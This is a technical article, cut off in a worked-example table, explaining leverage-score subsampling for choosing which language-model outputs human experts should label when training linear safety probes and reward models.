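# Choosing which model outputs humans should label: leverage-based subsampling for linear probes and reward models

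## The labelling problem and the terms needed to state it

Leverage-based subsampling is a method for choosing which items in a large collection people should label when items are easy to record but expensive to label. It uses the leverage score, a quantity from linear regression. The method is relevant to overseeing language models because a common way to monitor or grade a model's outputs is to fit a linear function to numbers recorded inside the model, and people have to supply the judgements that the function should reproduce.

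Suppose a team has recorded a language model's internal state on 100,000 answers to medical questions. It can pay clinicians to judge the safety of 500 answers, and it wants to use those judgements to build a scorer for the other 99,500. The labelling problem is choosing which 500 answers the clinicians should judge.

### Activations, probes and reward models

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes these anyway to produce its answer, so saving them takes little beyond storage space. Often one list per output is enough. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses the activations from a single layer at the last token, which are 3,584 numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters.

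*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) defines a probe as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict some feature of interest. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their later use as safety monitors that detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that work on the text.

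The simplest way to set the coefficients is least squares. Let x_i be the activations of output i, y_i the label a clinician gives it, and β the list of d coefficients. The probe's score for output i is the weighted sum x_i'β. Least squares sets β to minimize the sum of (y_i − x_i'β)² over the labelled outputs. The labels can be grades on a scale or 0s and 1s. For yes-or-no labels, many practitioners, including Wu and Wei, prefer logistic regression, which somewhat complicates choosing the outputs to label.

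A reward model scores outputs as people would. It usually learns from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes the model as giving each response its own score, with raters more likely to prefer the response that scores higher. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a whole language model. In the standard form described in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), the last step is a linear layer that maps the activations at the final token to the reward. Li and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only such a layer, either on numerical rewards by squared error or on comparisons. Training its 4,096 coefficients takes a few seconds, whereas even an efficient form of fine-tuning takes several hours. A reward model built this way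 is a linear probe for human preference, so methods that help choose labels for linear probes also help choose labels for it. If training also changes the rest of the network, activations recorded beforehand no longer describe the model exactly, and a selection based on them is only a rough guide.

Wu and Wei point out that a team must retrain its probe, with new labels, whenever it releases a new model or starts to monitor a new kind of harm. How useful 500 labels are depends heavily on the case. In telling true statements from false ones, Wu and Wei's more elaborate probe, which covers all layers and all tokens, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest attainable error on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 240 on a model with 72 billion.

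The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the property being monitored. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured learning curves for three properties on four language models. Probes achieved half of the attainable gain after a median of 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies, and 164 for replies that follow the user's instruction. Within a single kind of conversation, the three properties were about equally easy to learn. The gap arose mostly because examples from one kind of conversation transferred well to other kinds for high-stakes situations but poorly for instruction following. The choice of examples to label can therefore matter as much as their number.

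### The pool, the label budget and the order of events

The pool is all the recorded outputs that the team could send to its clinicians. Each output is one row of activations, or of features derived from them, and these rows form the design matrix X, which has n rows and d columns. The label budget m is the number of outputs that people can judge. Here n is 100,000 and m is 500. If d were the full 3,584, least squares could not determine the coefficients β from 500 labels, because infinitely many choices of β would fit them equally well. The team therefore has to compress the activations into fewer columns or add a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose it compresses them to 100 columns.

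Wang, Yu and Singh (2017), in *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models*, study this situation in general form. Their examples include thin-film synthesis, where the settings of every possible experiment are known but each run is slow and expensive, and measuring wind speed along Minnesota highways, where instruments can be placed only at certain intersections. In classical experimental design the experimenter sets the conditions freely, but here the rows already exist and the experimenter can choose only which ones to label. Trying every subset is infeasible because there are more than 10^1300 ways to pick 500 outputs from 100,000.

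Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, judge a selection by comparing the fit on the m chosen labels with the fit on labels for the whole pool. The first fit's total squared error over the whole pool should be at most 1 + ε times that of the second. This criterion is enough for a team that only wants to score the remaining 99,500 answers. Chen and Price separately treat the harder task of a team that will run its probe on next month's answers. Careful selection still keeps the number of labels down, but the pool must be large enough that a probe trained on all of it, fully labelled, would work on new outputs.

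Rows must be selected before they are labelled, which rules out many otherwise sensible methods. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) first select a subset of the unlabelled rows, then acquire labels and train on them. A rule that favours the examples on which a model has the largest error cannot be used in the selection step, because computing the error requires the label. Leverage scores depend only on the design matrix, as Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, so one can choose every row before seeing any label and request all the labels in parallel. The team can therefore send out a single batch, divided among however many clinicians are free that week. Methods that let early labels guide later choices can do better in principle,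 but they require several rounds of review. As a compromise, Zhang, Ning and Ruppert (2020), in *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints*, allow the selection to use the labels of a small pilot sample and no others.

### Saving labels and saving computation

Much of the research on subsampling aims to reduce computation rather than labelling. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation*, want to shorten the processing time of very large regressions. In this setting, all the data are already labelled, but the full fit takes too long. Li and Meng (2021), in *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression*, state that the full fit takes on the order of nd² operations, which a subsample of m rows reduces to md².

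In practice, the two aims lead to different choices about whether to compute leverage scores exactly. Exact scores are nearly useless to somebody short of computing time, because computing them is as slow as solving the regression, and Cohen and colleagues devote their paper to using rough estimates instead. For the team with the medical answers, nd² is a billion operations, which is trivial work for a laptop compared with 500 clinical reviews, so the team can compute the scores exactly.

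Conversely, some techniques that save computation waste labels. One is to fit many random subsamples separately and average the results. Li and Meng observe that this lowers the variance but takes far more labels than a single subsample, so it is unsuitable when labels are scarce. Another is the sampling method of Zhang and colleagues for logistic regression, which is optimal in a precise sense but needs the complete set of labels to compute its sampling probabilities. Leverage sampling for least squares is one of the older methods that can be used when labels are scarce, though Kolossov and colleagues remark that it was designed to approximate the solution on the full sample rather than to achieve a small error on new data. When a paper reports large savings from subsampling, those savings may therefore be in computation rather than labels.

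### The leverage score

Checkervarty's result suggests choosing examples that cover the different kinds of output. In that study every example carried a tag for its kind. A pool of recorded outputs has no tags, so coverage has to come from the activations themselves. The leverage score measures it row by row:

h_i = x_i'(X'X)^-1 x_i

If the whole pool were labelled, least squares would give the coefficients (X'X)^-1 X'y. Multiplying them by X gives the fitted values, which are the probe's scores on its own training data. These equal Hy, where H = X(X'X)^-1 X'. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"), their symbol for the fitted values. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels, and the leverage h_i, the i-th diagonal entry of H, is the weight of output i's own label in its fitted value. If a clinician raised the grade of that output by one point,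 the probe's score for it would rise by h_i points. At a leverage of 1, the fit passes exactly through the label, so the probe's score reproduces any mistake in it. H doesn't depend on the labels, so the team can compute it before labelling begins.

The other way starts from the signal. For any coefficients β, the probe assigns the pool a set of scores whose squares add up to some total, and output i contributes (x_i'β)² of it. Leverage is the largest share of that total that row i can have under any choice of β. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Computing Lewis Weights to High Precision by Fixed-Point Iteration*, derives this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

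(x_i'β)² ≤ [x_i'(X'X)^-1 x_i] · [β'X'Xβ]

The first bracket is h_i and the second is the total. Equality holds when β = (X'X)^-1 x_i, so the two definitions agree. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (2023) describes a row with a high score as more "exceptional". Some pattern of coefficients shows up almost entirely in that row, so labels on the other rows would reveal almost nothing about it.

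A pool of four outputs and two columns illustrates both readings of the leverage score. Three rows are (1, 0) and the fourth is (0, 1). Least squares sets the first coefficient to the average of the first three labels and the second coefficient to the fourth label. Each of the first three labels has weight 1/3 in its own fitted value and the fourth has weight 1, so the leverage scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The first three rows are interchangeable, but the team must label the fourth output to estimate the second coefficient. With a budget of two labels, a random pair includes that output only half the time.

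The four scores add up to 2, the number of columns, and this holds in general. The sum of the h_i is the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace does not change when the factors of a product rotate, so

h_1 + … + h_n = tr[X(X'X)^-1 X'] = tr[(X'X)^-1 X'X] = tr(I_d) = d

where I_d is the d-by-d identity matrix. (If some columns duplicate others, X'X has no inverse. A generalised inverse takes its place, and the sum is the number of independent columns.) The pool thus shares out a fixed total of leverage. With 100 columns and 100,000 rows the average score is 0.001, and an output with a score of 0.5 stands out five-hundredfold.

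Uniform random selection tends to miss such rows. Chen and Price give the extreme case of a row at right angles to all the others, which has leverage 1 and whose label no other label can replace. If the team drew 500 of its 100,000 outputs with equal probability, it would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including that row. If it made 500 draws with probability proportional to leverage, each draw would have a 1/100 chance of picking the row, and the chance of picking it at least once would be above 99 per cent.

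It is less clear whether that row deserves a clinician's time. It may be a garbled answer unlike any other, and missing it would spoil one prediction in 100,000. A high score shows that the other rows cover an output badly, but it is not evidence that the output is harmful or that the probe would get it wrong. Kinds of conversation also need not match directions in activation space. Checkervarty found no property of the test activations that was a better predictor of how many examples a probe needed than what the probe monitored.

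### When a human judgement is worth its price

Most training data for probes involve few or no human judgements. According to Checkervarty, the data are almost always synthetic conversations that a language model writes to specification. Wu and Wei built datasets of up to a million examples, and many of the labels follow from how the examples were made, as when they replace the answer in a true factual statement with a wrong one. When labels are known in this way, or a language model can judge outputs reliably, there is no reason to limit the number of labels and little reason to choose carefully which outputs to label.

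Human review is worthwhile when the reliability of the automatic judge is in doubt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors of such judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer. Collecting more automatic labels does not correct these errors, because the new labels repeat them. Comparing judges with each other does not help much either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, compared several candidate judges and concluded that the comparisons could not show whether any judge was correct. Determining that required an expert, and the evaluation plan calls for a small sample of responses to avoid overburdening the expert. *Thomson* (2026) likewise treats expert annotations as the standard for ultimately validating judges, and experts as expensive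 and low-throughput.

The other case is a subject in which the judge lacks expertise. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. At that rate and one answer an hour, the team's 500 reviews would cost $250,000 and the whole pool $50 million. The few labels may also be used to label other outputs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes to spread a limited set of preference labels over a larger body of data, then trains a model on that data. A badly chosen set would therefore also harm the labels on outputs that nobody read and the model trained on them.

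Human labels are not automatically a gold standard. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found agreement too low to trust either human or machine labels for training a classifier. It recommended checking for each new task whether a language model does better than trained non-expert annotators. Disagreement also reduces the number of outputs a fixed budget can cover. If two clinicians must read each output, 500 reviews cover 250 outputs.

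A team that has reason to pay for human judgement still faces two questions about using leverage to choose which outputs to review. The first is how many reviews it saves compared with drawing outputs at random. The second is what happens to the result when the model under review can influence which outputs people see. This question arises because the leverage scores are computed entirely from that model's activations.

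## Choosing a selection rule for least squares

How many reviews a team saves depends on how it selects outputs. It could review the 500 outputs with the highest leverage scores, draw outputs at random with probability proportional to their scores, or select them using some other function of the activations. The right choice depends on what the team wants from the probe and how much it trusts the linear model.

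### Random selection with weights

Suppose the team gives output i a selection probability π_i, with the n probabilities adding up to 1, and makes m independent draws. If the same output comes up twice, the team reuses its label. Outputs with a high chance of selection will be over-represented in the labelled sample, and a plain fit will lean towards them. The inverse-probability weight corrects for this. The team chooses the coefficients β that minimize

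Σ (y_i − x_i'β)² / (mπ_i), summed over the m draws

For any fixed β, output i appears in the sample mπ_i times on average, and each appearance adds its squared error divided by mπ_i to the sum. The expected sum is therefore the squared error over the whole pool, for any nonzero probabilities.

*Optimal Subsampling Approaches for Large Sample Linear Regression* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2015) compares the weighted fit with an unweighted fit to the same sample. If the linear model is exactly right and the noise variance is equal across rows, the unweighted fit estimates the coefficients with less variance, except under uniform sampling, where the two fits are identical. But if the linear model is only an approximation, the unweighted fit is biased, and labelling more outputs does not remove the bias. As the sample grows, it approaches the fit the team would get by labelling the whole pool and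 weighting each output by π_i, instead of the fit that weights all outputs equally. A team that wants its probe to represent the pool should therefore keep the weights.

### The variance of the weighted fit

To compare probabilities, assume for now that each label is a true linear score x_i'β plus noise ε_i with mean zero and variance σ², the same for every output. The noise might come from clinicians who grade a little differently from day to day. Write β̃ for the weighted fit. Solving the weighted least-squares problem gives

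β̃ − β = A^-1 b, where A = Σ x_i x_i'/(mπ_i) and b = Σ x_i ε_i/(mπ_i)

and both sums run over the draws. The average value of A is X'X, so with enough draws (X'X)^-1 can stand in for A^-1. The remaining randomness is in b. A single draw picks output i with probability π_i and then adds x_i ε_i/(mπ_i), so its covariance is the sum over the pool of π_i · σ² x_i x_i'/(mπ_i)². Multiplying by the m draws and simplifying gives the leading variance:

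Var(β̃) ≈ (σ²/m) (X'X)^-1 [Σ x_i x_i'/π_i] (X'X)^-1, summed over the pool

*Asymptotic Analysis of Sampling Estimators for Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra Algorithms* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for large pools. Their version adds the term σ²(X'X)^-1, the variance that would remain if the team labelled the whole pool. With 500 labels from a pool of 100,000, that term is negligible.

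The variance is a d-by-d matrix, and the team has to turn it into a single number before it can minimize anything. A-optimality uses the summed variance of the coefficients. The pool-prediction criterion, also called V-optimality, uses the variance of the predictions, averaged or summed over the pool. For the weighted fit these are

- coefficients: (σ²/m) Σ ‖(X'X)^-1 x_i‖² / π_i
- predictions, summed over the pool: (σ²/m) Σ h_i / π_i

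where the bars denote the length of a vector. The leverage score appears in the second line because the squared length of X(X'X)^-1 x_i is x_i'(X'X)^-1 x_i, which is h_i.

Both expressions have the form Σ a_i²/π_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ a_i)², with equality when π_i is proportional to a_i. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the length of (X'X)^-1 x_i for estimating the coefficients, and to the square root of leverage for predicting over the pool. Ma and colleagues obtain both rules, neither of which is the same as sampling in proportion to leverage itself.

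For most probes, the prediction rule is the more natural choice. The summed variance of the coefficients depends on the units of the columns. Multiplying one activation by ten doesn't change the leverage scores or the predictions the probe can make, but it does change the A-optimal probabilities. The coefficient rule makes sense when the coefficients themselves matter, such as when a researcher wants to interpret the probe's direction. Li and Meng point out that the two rules agree when X'X is the identity matrix. A team can arrange this by whitening the data, which means multiplying every row by (X'X)^(-1/2).

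Ma and colleagues also consider a team that wants to reproduce the fully labelled fit rather than estimate the true coefficients. The optimal probabilities for predictions are then proportional to the square root of h_i(1 − h_i). This rule would never select an output with leverage 1, even though the only output that can determine the second coefficient in the previous section's pool of four has leverage 1. The formula fails here because it replaces A with X'X, which is valid only when the sample already covers every direction. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring every probability to be above zero. The same weakness affects all the optimal probabilities when the budget is small.

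### Why leverage sampling ties with uniform sampling

Putting particular probabilities into the prediction formula gives a result that is easy to miss. Under uniform sampling π_i is 1/n, and Σ h_i/π_i is n times the sum of the leverage scores, or n·d. Under leverage sampling π_i is h_i/d, so every term of the sum equals d, and n terms again give n·d. In both cases the prediction variance summed over the pool is

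n·d·σ²/m

to leading order, or d·σ²/m per output. With 100 columns and 500 labels that is 0.2σ². When noise is equal across rows, then, sampling in proportion to leverage does not make the average prediction any more precise than drawing at random. Sampling by the square root of leverage gives (Σ √h_i)²·σ²/m, which is smaller unless all the scores are equal.

The gain depends on how uneven the scores are. In the pool of four outputs, with scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, the square-root rule lowers the variance by only 7 per cent. For a larger example, suppose that 99,000 of the medical answers are about common conditions and 1,000 are about rare ones, that each kind varies along its own 50 of the 100 columns, and that all answers of a kind have the same leverage. The scores are about 0.0005 for a common answer and 0.05 for a rare one. The table shows the average allocation of 500 draws and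 the prediction variance given by the leading formula, in multiples of σ².

| Probabilities | Draws: common | Draws: rare | Variance: common answer | Variance: rare answer | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 495 | 5 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Square root of leverage | 454 | 46 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Half uniform, half leverage | 372 | 128 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Leverage | 250 | 250 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

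Uniform sampling does well on common answers and very badly on rare ones. Leverage sampling moves half of the reviews to 1 per cent of the pool, which makes predictions worse for common answers and much better for rare ones. The average error is exactly the same under both rules. By the formula, the square-root rule would need 300 labels to match the average error that either of the other rules reaches with 500.

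That saving is not available with a budget of 500 labels, however. The rare answers have 50 coefficients of their own. Uniform sampling would label about 5 rare answers and the square-root rule about 46, so under either rule the least-squares problem would have no unique solution in most samples. Leverage sampling would label 250. With 5,000 labels, the square-root rule would draw about 457 rare answers, and its advantage in the average would be real. At small budgets, leverage sampling provides coverage of every direction, which is assumed when calculating the leading variance.

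The simulations by Zhu and colleagues fit this account. They drew samples of 100 to 6,400 rows from artificial pools of 50,000 rows and 50 columns. With normally distributed rows, which have fairly even leverage, no rule was clearly better than uniform sampling. As leverage became more uneven, all the non-uniform rules did better than uniform sampling, including plain leverage sampling. Based on the leading variance, plain leverage sampling should have no such advantage, so the improvement presumably came from better coverage.

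Mixing the two kinds of draw is a sensible compromise. The leading variance of a mixture is never higher than n·d·σ²/m, and in the example an even mixture gets most of the benefit of the square-root rule while still supplying 128 labels for the 50 rare coefficients. The uniform part also keeps every probability above a minimum, which prevents an output with a tiny leverage score from receiving an enormous weight when it is drawn. Li and Meng report that the usual advice is to make 80 to 90 per cent of the probability proportional to leverage and spread the rest evenly.

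A team that cares more about its worst prediction than about the average can use G-optimality, which means choosing rows to minimize the largest prediction variance in the pool. For an unweighted fit, the prediction variances at the m labelled points always average d·σ²/m, for the same reason that leverage scores add up to d, so the largest variance in the pool cannot be lower than that. Leverage sampling reaches this lower bound in the two-kind pool, where every answer has a variance of 0.20σ², but generally not in less regular pools.

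### The worst-case guarantee

Equal noise is a strong assumption for human judgements of a language model's answers. The best-known result on leverage sampling does without it. Fix any design matrix and any labels, however badly a linear function fits them. If the team draws rows in proportion to leverage, labels them and computes the weighted fit, then about d log d + d/ε labels are enough for

‖Xβ̃ − y‖² ≤ (1 + ε) · min ‖Xβ − y‖²

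with high probability. This is the standard by which Chen and Price judge a selection. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* traces the guarantee to several papers that reached it independently and states a version that holds with probability 99 per cent. The probability refers only to the team's own random draws.

The two parts of the label count have different origins. Let r_i be the error that the fully labelled fit makes on output i. The variance calculation still works with r_i in place of the noise ε_i, and it puts the expected excess error of the weighted fit at roughly

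(1/m) Σ h_i r_i² / π_i

With equal noise, r_i² is about σ² everywhere and this is the earlier formula. With arbitrary labels, the errors could all be on a few outputs, and the worst case is when those outputs have the largest h_i/π_i. Leverage sampling makes h_i/π_i equal to d for every output, so the excess is d/m times the total squared error, wherever the errors are. Keeping the excess below a fraction ε of that total takes d/ε labels. No other probabilities have a smaller worst case, because the leverage scores add up to d and the probabilities to 1, so at least one ratio must be d or more. In the two-kind pool, where d is 100, the largest ratio is 5,000 under uniform sampling, about 550 under the square-root rule and just under 200 under the even mixture.

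The square-root rule is therefore best if errors are spread evenly over the pool, and the leverage rule is best if they could be anywhere. The even mixture at most doubles the worst-case ratio.

The d log d part is needed for coverage, meaning that A must be close to X'X in all directions at once. *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity* (Gajjar, Tai and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which d rows each measure one coefficient and all the other rows are zero. Leverage sampling draws only those d rows, but it draws them independently, so some rows repeat before others appear. With 100 such rows and 500 draws, the chance of missing at least one is still close to a half. Collecting all d rows takes about d log d draws, because most draws are duplicates once only a few rows are missing.

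Chen and Price later removed the logarithm from the bound with a more careful sampling procedure, which reduces the number of labels needed to the order of d/ε. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even if it chooses each output after seeing the earlier labels. However, *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* describes the procedure as complex, with apparently large constants, and reports no gain over independent leverage sampling in initial experiments.

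For the team with 500 reviews, the guarantee is mainly a reason to prefer one rule to another. With 100 columns and ε = 0.1, d log d + d/ε is about 1,460, and this must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The guarantee is also relative to the best linear probe, so if no linear function of the activations predicts safety well, a probe that meets the guarantee will still be poor.

### Choosing a fixed set of outputs

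A team that fully trusts the linear model and the equal-noise assumption needs neither random draws nor weights. If it labels a fixed set S and fits ordinary least squares, the covariance of the coefficients is σ²(X_S'X_S)^-1, where X_S contains the chosen rows. The A-optimal subset is the set of m rows that minimizes the trace of (X_S'X_S)^-1. The D-optimal subset maximizes the determinant of the information matrix X_S'X_S, and so minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the coefficients. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimal designs coincide with G-optimal designs, which minimize the largest prediction variance, if the experimenter may split the budget in fractions.

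Real budgets come in whole reviews, and that makes the problem hard. The value of a row depends on which other rows are in the set, so the team can't score rows one at a time and take the best. It would have to compare whole sets, and there are far too many to try. Wang and colleagues get around this with a relaxation. Instead of a yes-or-no decision, each row gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, the weights add up to m, and the team minimizes

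trace of (Σ w_i x_i x_i')^-1

This problem is convex, so standard methods find its global minimum. Every subset corresponds to weights of 0 and 1, so the minimum is a lower bound on the objective value of any subset.

The optimal weights are usually fractional, so the team has to turn them into a list of outputs. Wang and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. The first includes each row at random with probability w_i, which keeps to the budget only approximately. The second is a greedy procedure that returns at most m rows. They prove that the greedy subset's summed coefficient variance is at most 1 + d(d + 1)/(2(m − d + 1)) times the optimum. For 100 columns and 500 labels that factor is 13.6, which is too loose to be much use, although they conjecture that the true excess is only of the order of d/(m − d). The relaxed minimum is more helpful in practice because it is a lower bound on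 the variance of any subset within the budget. A team can divide the trace for its chosen subset by this minimum. If the ratio is 1.05, no other subset within the budget could reduce the variance by more than about 5 per cent.

The team can also use the A-optimal solver for the pool-prediction criterion by running it on the whitened rows. After whitening, the trace for a subset equals the prediction variance summed over the original pool, in units of σ².

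A fixed rule that takes less computation is to select the rows with the highest leverage, as Chasiotis and Karlis (2023) do in *On the selection of optimal subdata for big data regression*. In simulations with 50 columns and 1,000 selected rows, this rule estimated the slopes more accurately than a method that takes the extremes of each column. It also beat a method that looks for rows near the corners of the data, though only slightly when the columns were independent and uniform. Its error kept falling as the pool grew from 5,000 to a million rows, because a larger pool contains more extreme rows. The simulations tested only labels from a model of exactly the form that the team would be fitting. Ranking by leverage can also select rows that all resemble one another, a danger the comparison leaves out. In the two-kind pool, the 500 highest scores all belong to answers about rare conditions,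 so the probe would learn nothing about the other 99 per cent. Chasiotis and Karlis guard against this by adding rows until the selection covers the directions evenly enough.

*D-optimal Subsampling Design for Multiple Linear Regression on Massive Data* (Glemser and Schwabe, 2023) shows that if the distribution of the rows is known, the D-optimal design becomes a simple test that accepts or rejects each row. The method suits problems with very many rows and only a few columns. For activations, an assumed distribution would be hard to justify.

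Every fixed rule gives up the worst-case guarantee. Suppose all 100,000 rows are identical, so that the probe can only predict an average, and a rule picks 500 of them. If those 500 answers happen to be unsafe (label 1) and all the rest are safe (label 0), the probe will predict 1 for everything, and its squared error will be 200 times that of the best fit. The team could not have foreseen this from the rows, since they are all the same. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, following Chen and Price, notes more generally that for any fixed selection of a few rows, there are labels that concentrate all the error on exactly those rows. With random draws, such a coincidence is very unlikely.

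### Spreading out a random sample

Independent draws sometimes leave gaps. A fixed grid avoids them but lacks the guarantee that independent draws provide. Pivotal sampling, a technique from survey statistics, avoids gaps and keeps the guarantee. Each output's chance of selection is still proportional to its leverage, up to a maximum of 1, but the method chooses between similar outputs, so the sample rarely contains both.

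The version in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* first sorts the pool into a binary tree. It splits the outputs into two equal halves along the direction in which they vary most, then splits each half in the same way until every output is on its own. Neighbours in the tree are then similar outputs, and they compete in pairs:

- If the two probabilities add up to 1 or less, one output takes over the whole sum and the other drops out. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the first output continues with 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases, and the second does so in the other 40 per cent.
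- If they add up to more than 1, the procedure selects one output immediately, and the other continues with the remainder. With 0.5 and 0.7, one output is in the sample and the other goes on with 0.2.

The output that continues is then paired with the one that continues from the neighbouring pair, and this repeats up the tree. Each output is sampled with exactly its original probability, so the usual weights still apply, and the sample contains exactly m outputs. The paper proves that on the order of d log d + d/ε labels still suffice. For fitting a polynomial in one variable, it proves a bound without the log d factor.

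In the reported tests, pivotal sampling needed far fewer labels than independent leverage sampling. The tests fitted polynomials to the results of physical simulations, such as the largest displacement of a vibrating spring, and counted the labels needed for a squared error within 10 per cent of the fully labelled fit. On three problems with two input parameters (91 columns), pivotal sampling needed 450, 442 and 492 labels, against 924, 814 and 903 for independent sampling, a saving of 46 to 51 per cent. On a problem with three parameters (286 columns), the saving was 38 per cent. With a looser target of twice the error of the fully labelled fit, the savings were 21 to 31 per cent.

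Pivotal sampling will probably help less on a probe than it did in these tests, for two reasons. First, the columns in the tests were all functions of two or three underlying numbers, so the sample only had to be spread over a small space. The paper cautions that when the rows are raw points in d dimensions, almost any sample of this size is already well spread, and a hundred columns of compressed activations are probably closer to that case. Second, the test labels were smooth and free of noise. Spreading the sample reduces errors that neighbouring outputs share, but not independent noise, because the leading noise variance depends only on each output's own chance of selection. If most of the probe's error comes from clinicians' inconsistency, pivotal sampling will save few reviews. It is still quick to run and has essentially the same guarantee, so a team loses little by using it.

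### Using known limits on the coefficients

Sometimes the team knows something about the coefficients before it collects any labels. In their work on constrained regression, Gajjar and colleagues show how to use such knowledge to choose rows. Suppose the coefficients must lie in a set C. The method encloses C in an ellipsoid, described by a matrix Q that is large in the directions where C is narrow, and replaces the leverage score with

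x_i'(X'X + λQ)^-1 x_i

λ controls how much weight the constraint gets. If an output's label mainly gives information about a coefficient already confined to a narrow range, the output gets a low score because the label could change little. The scores add up to an effective dimension, which is at most d and can be much smaller. If C is a sphere, the score is the ridge leverage score, which many teams will need anyway when they have more columns than labels.

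When C is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the label count has the same form as before, but the effective dimension replaces d outside the logarithm. When C is not convex, the accuracy term grows from 1/ε to 1/ε². Gajjar and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, using an example in which every coefficient must be 1 or −1. They also show that a team with a convex constraint can keep the ordinary guarantee without the new scores. The team samples by plain leverage, fits without the constraint, and then chooses the allowed coefficients whose predictions over the pool are closest to those of the unconstrained fit.

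The experiments show lower errors at equal label budgets but don't give a percentage of labels saved. One test predicted the temperature at the middle of a heated rod from 35 polynomial terms, with tight limits on the higher-order coefficients. With 35 labels, the new method's median squared error was 1.243 times the best possible under those limits. Uniform sampling was the best alternative at 1.330, ahead of both plain and ridge leverage. The new method's excess error was about a quarter lower than that of uniform sampling, and the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

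Choosing λ requires estimating how well the best allowed fit would do, and Gajjar and colleagues computed this from the complete set of labels in most of their experiments. When they estimated it from 50 preliminary labels out of a budget of 200 to 500, the method was sometimes better and sometimes worse than plain leverage sampling with the whole budget. Taking a preliminary sample also prevents the team from sending out all its reviews in one batch. The method is most attractive when there are very few labels and the limits on the coefficients differ sharply between directions. It adds nothing to ridge leverage for a probe whose only constraint is a cap on the overall size of the coefficients.

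### The rules side by side

In the table, "equal noise" means that the linear model is correct and the noise has the same variance for every output. All the random rules use inverse-probability weights.

| Goal | Rule | What the team must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise coefficients | Draw in proportion to the length of (X'X)^-1 x_i | The design matrix; equal noise | Lowest leading coefficient variance of any weighted random sample |
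| Precise predictions on average over the pool | Draw in proportion to the square root of leverage | The design matrix; equal noise; a budget large enough to cover rare directions | Leading prediction variance never above that of uniform or leverage sampling |
| Protection against unexpected labels | Draw in proportion to leverage, or mix such draws with uniform ones | The design matrix | Squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the fully labelled fit, from about d log d + d/ε labels |
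| The same protection with fewer gaps in the sample | Pivotal sampling with leverage probabilities | The design matrix; a tree that groups similar outputs | The same order of labels; one logarithm fewer for polynomials in one variable |
| Use of known limits on the coefficients | Draw in proportion to x_i'(X'X + λQ)^-1 x_i | The design matrix; the constraint; a rough estimate of the best achievable error | The same factor 1 + ε, with the effective dimension largely replacing d if the constraint is convex |
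| Lowest variance from a fixed set | Solve the relaxed A-optimal problem and round the weights | The design matrix; equal noise | A computable limit on how far the set is from the best one; none for arbitrary labels |

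## Running the selection on activations: steps and a worked example

The selection rules assume a finished design matrix with fewer columns than labels. Recorded activations rarely come in that form, and how a team prepares them changes which outputs people label.

The procedure has ten steps:

1. Fix the pool.
2. Choose the layer and the way to combine tokens.
3. Centre and scale the columns.
4. Remove or merge near-duplicates.
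5. Reduce the number of dimensions, or set a penalty.
6. Compute the scores.
7. Draw the sample.
8. Send the sample out for blind review.
9. Fit the probe with weights.
10. Test the probe on separately drawn random outputs.

### A pool small enough to work by hand

Suppose a team has a pool of 1,000 medical answers and can review 20 of them. The matrix X has one row per answer and two columns. The 990 answers about common conditions all have the row (1, 0), and the 10 answers about a rare condition have the row (0, 1). X'X is a diagonal matrix with entries 990 and 10, so each common answer has a leverage of 1/990 and each rare answer has a leverage of 1/10. Least squares sets each coefficient to the average label of the corresponding kind of answer.

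Each uniform draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking a rare answer, so 20 draws include none with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. In that case, there is no data from which to estimate the second coefficient. The table compares the three rules for 20 independent draws.

| | Uniform | Square root of leverage | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected draws, common / rare | 19.8 / 0.2 | 18.2 / 1.8 | 10 / 10 |
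| Chance of drawing no rare answer | 0.82 | 0.15 | One in a million |
| Weight of a common label | 50 | 54.5 | 99 |
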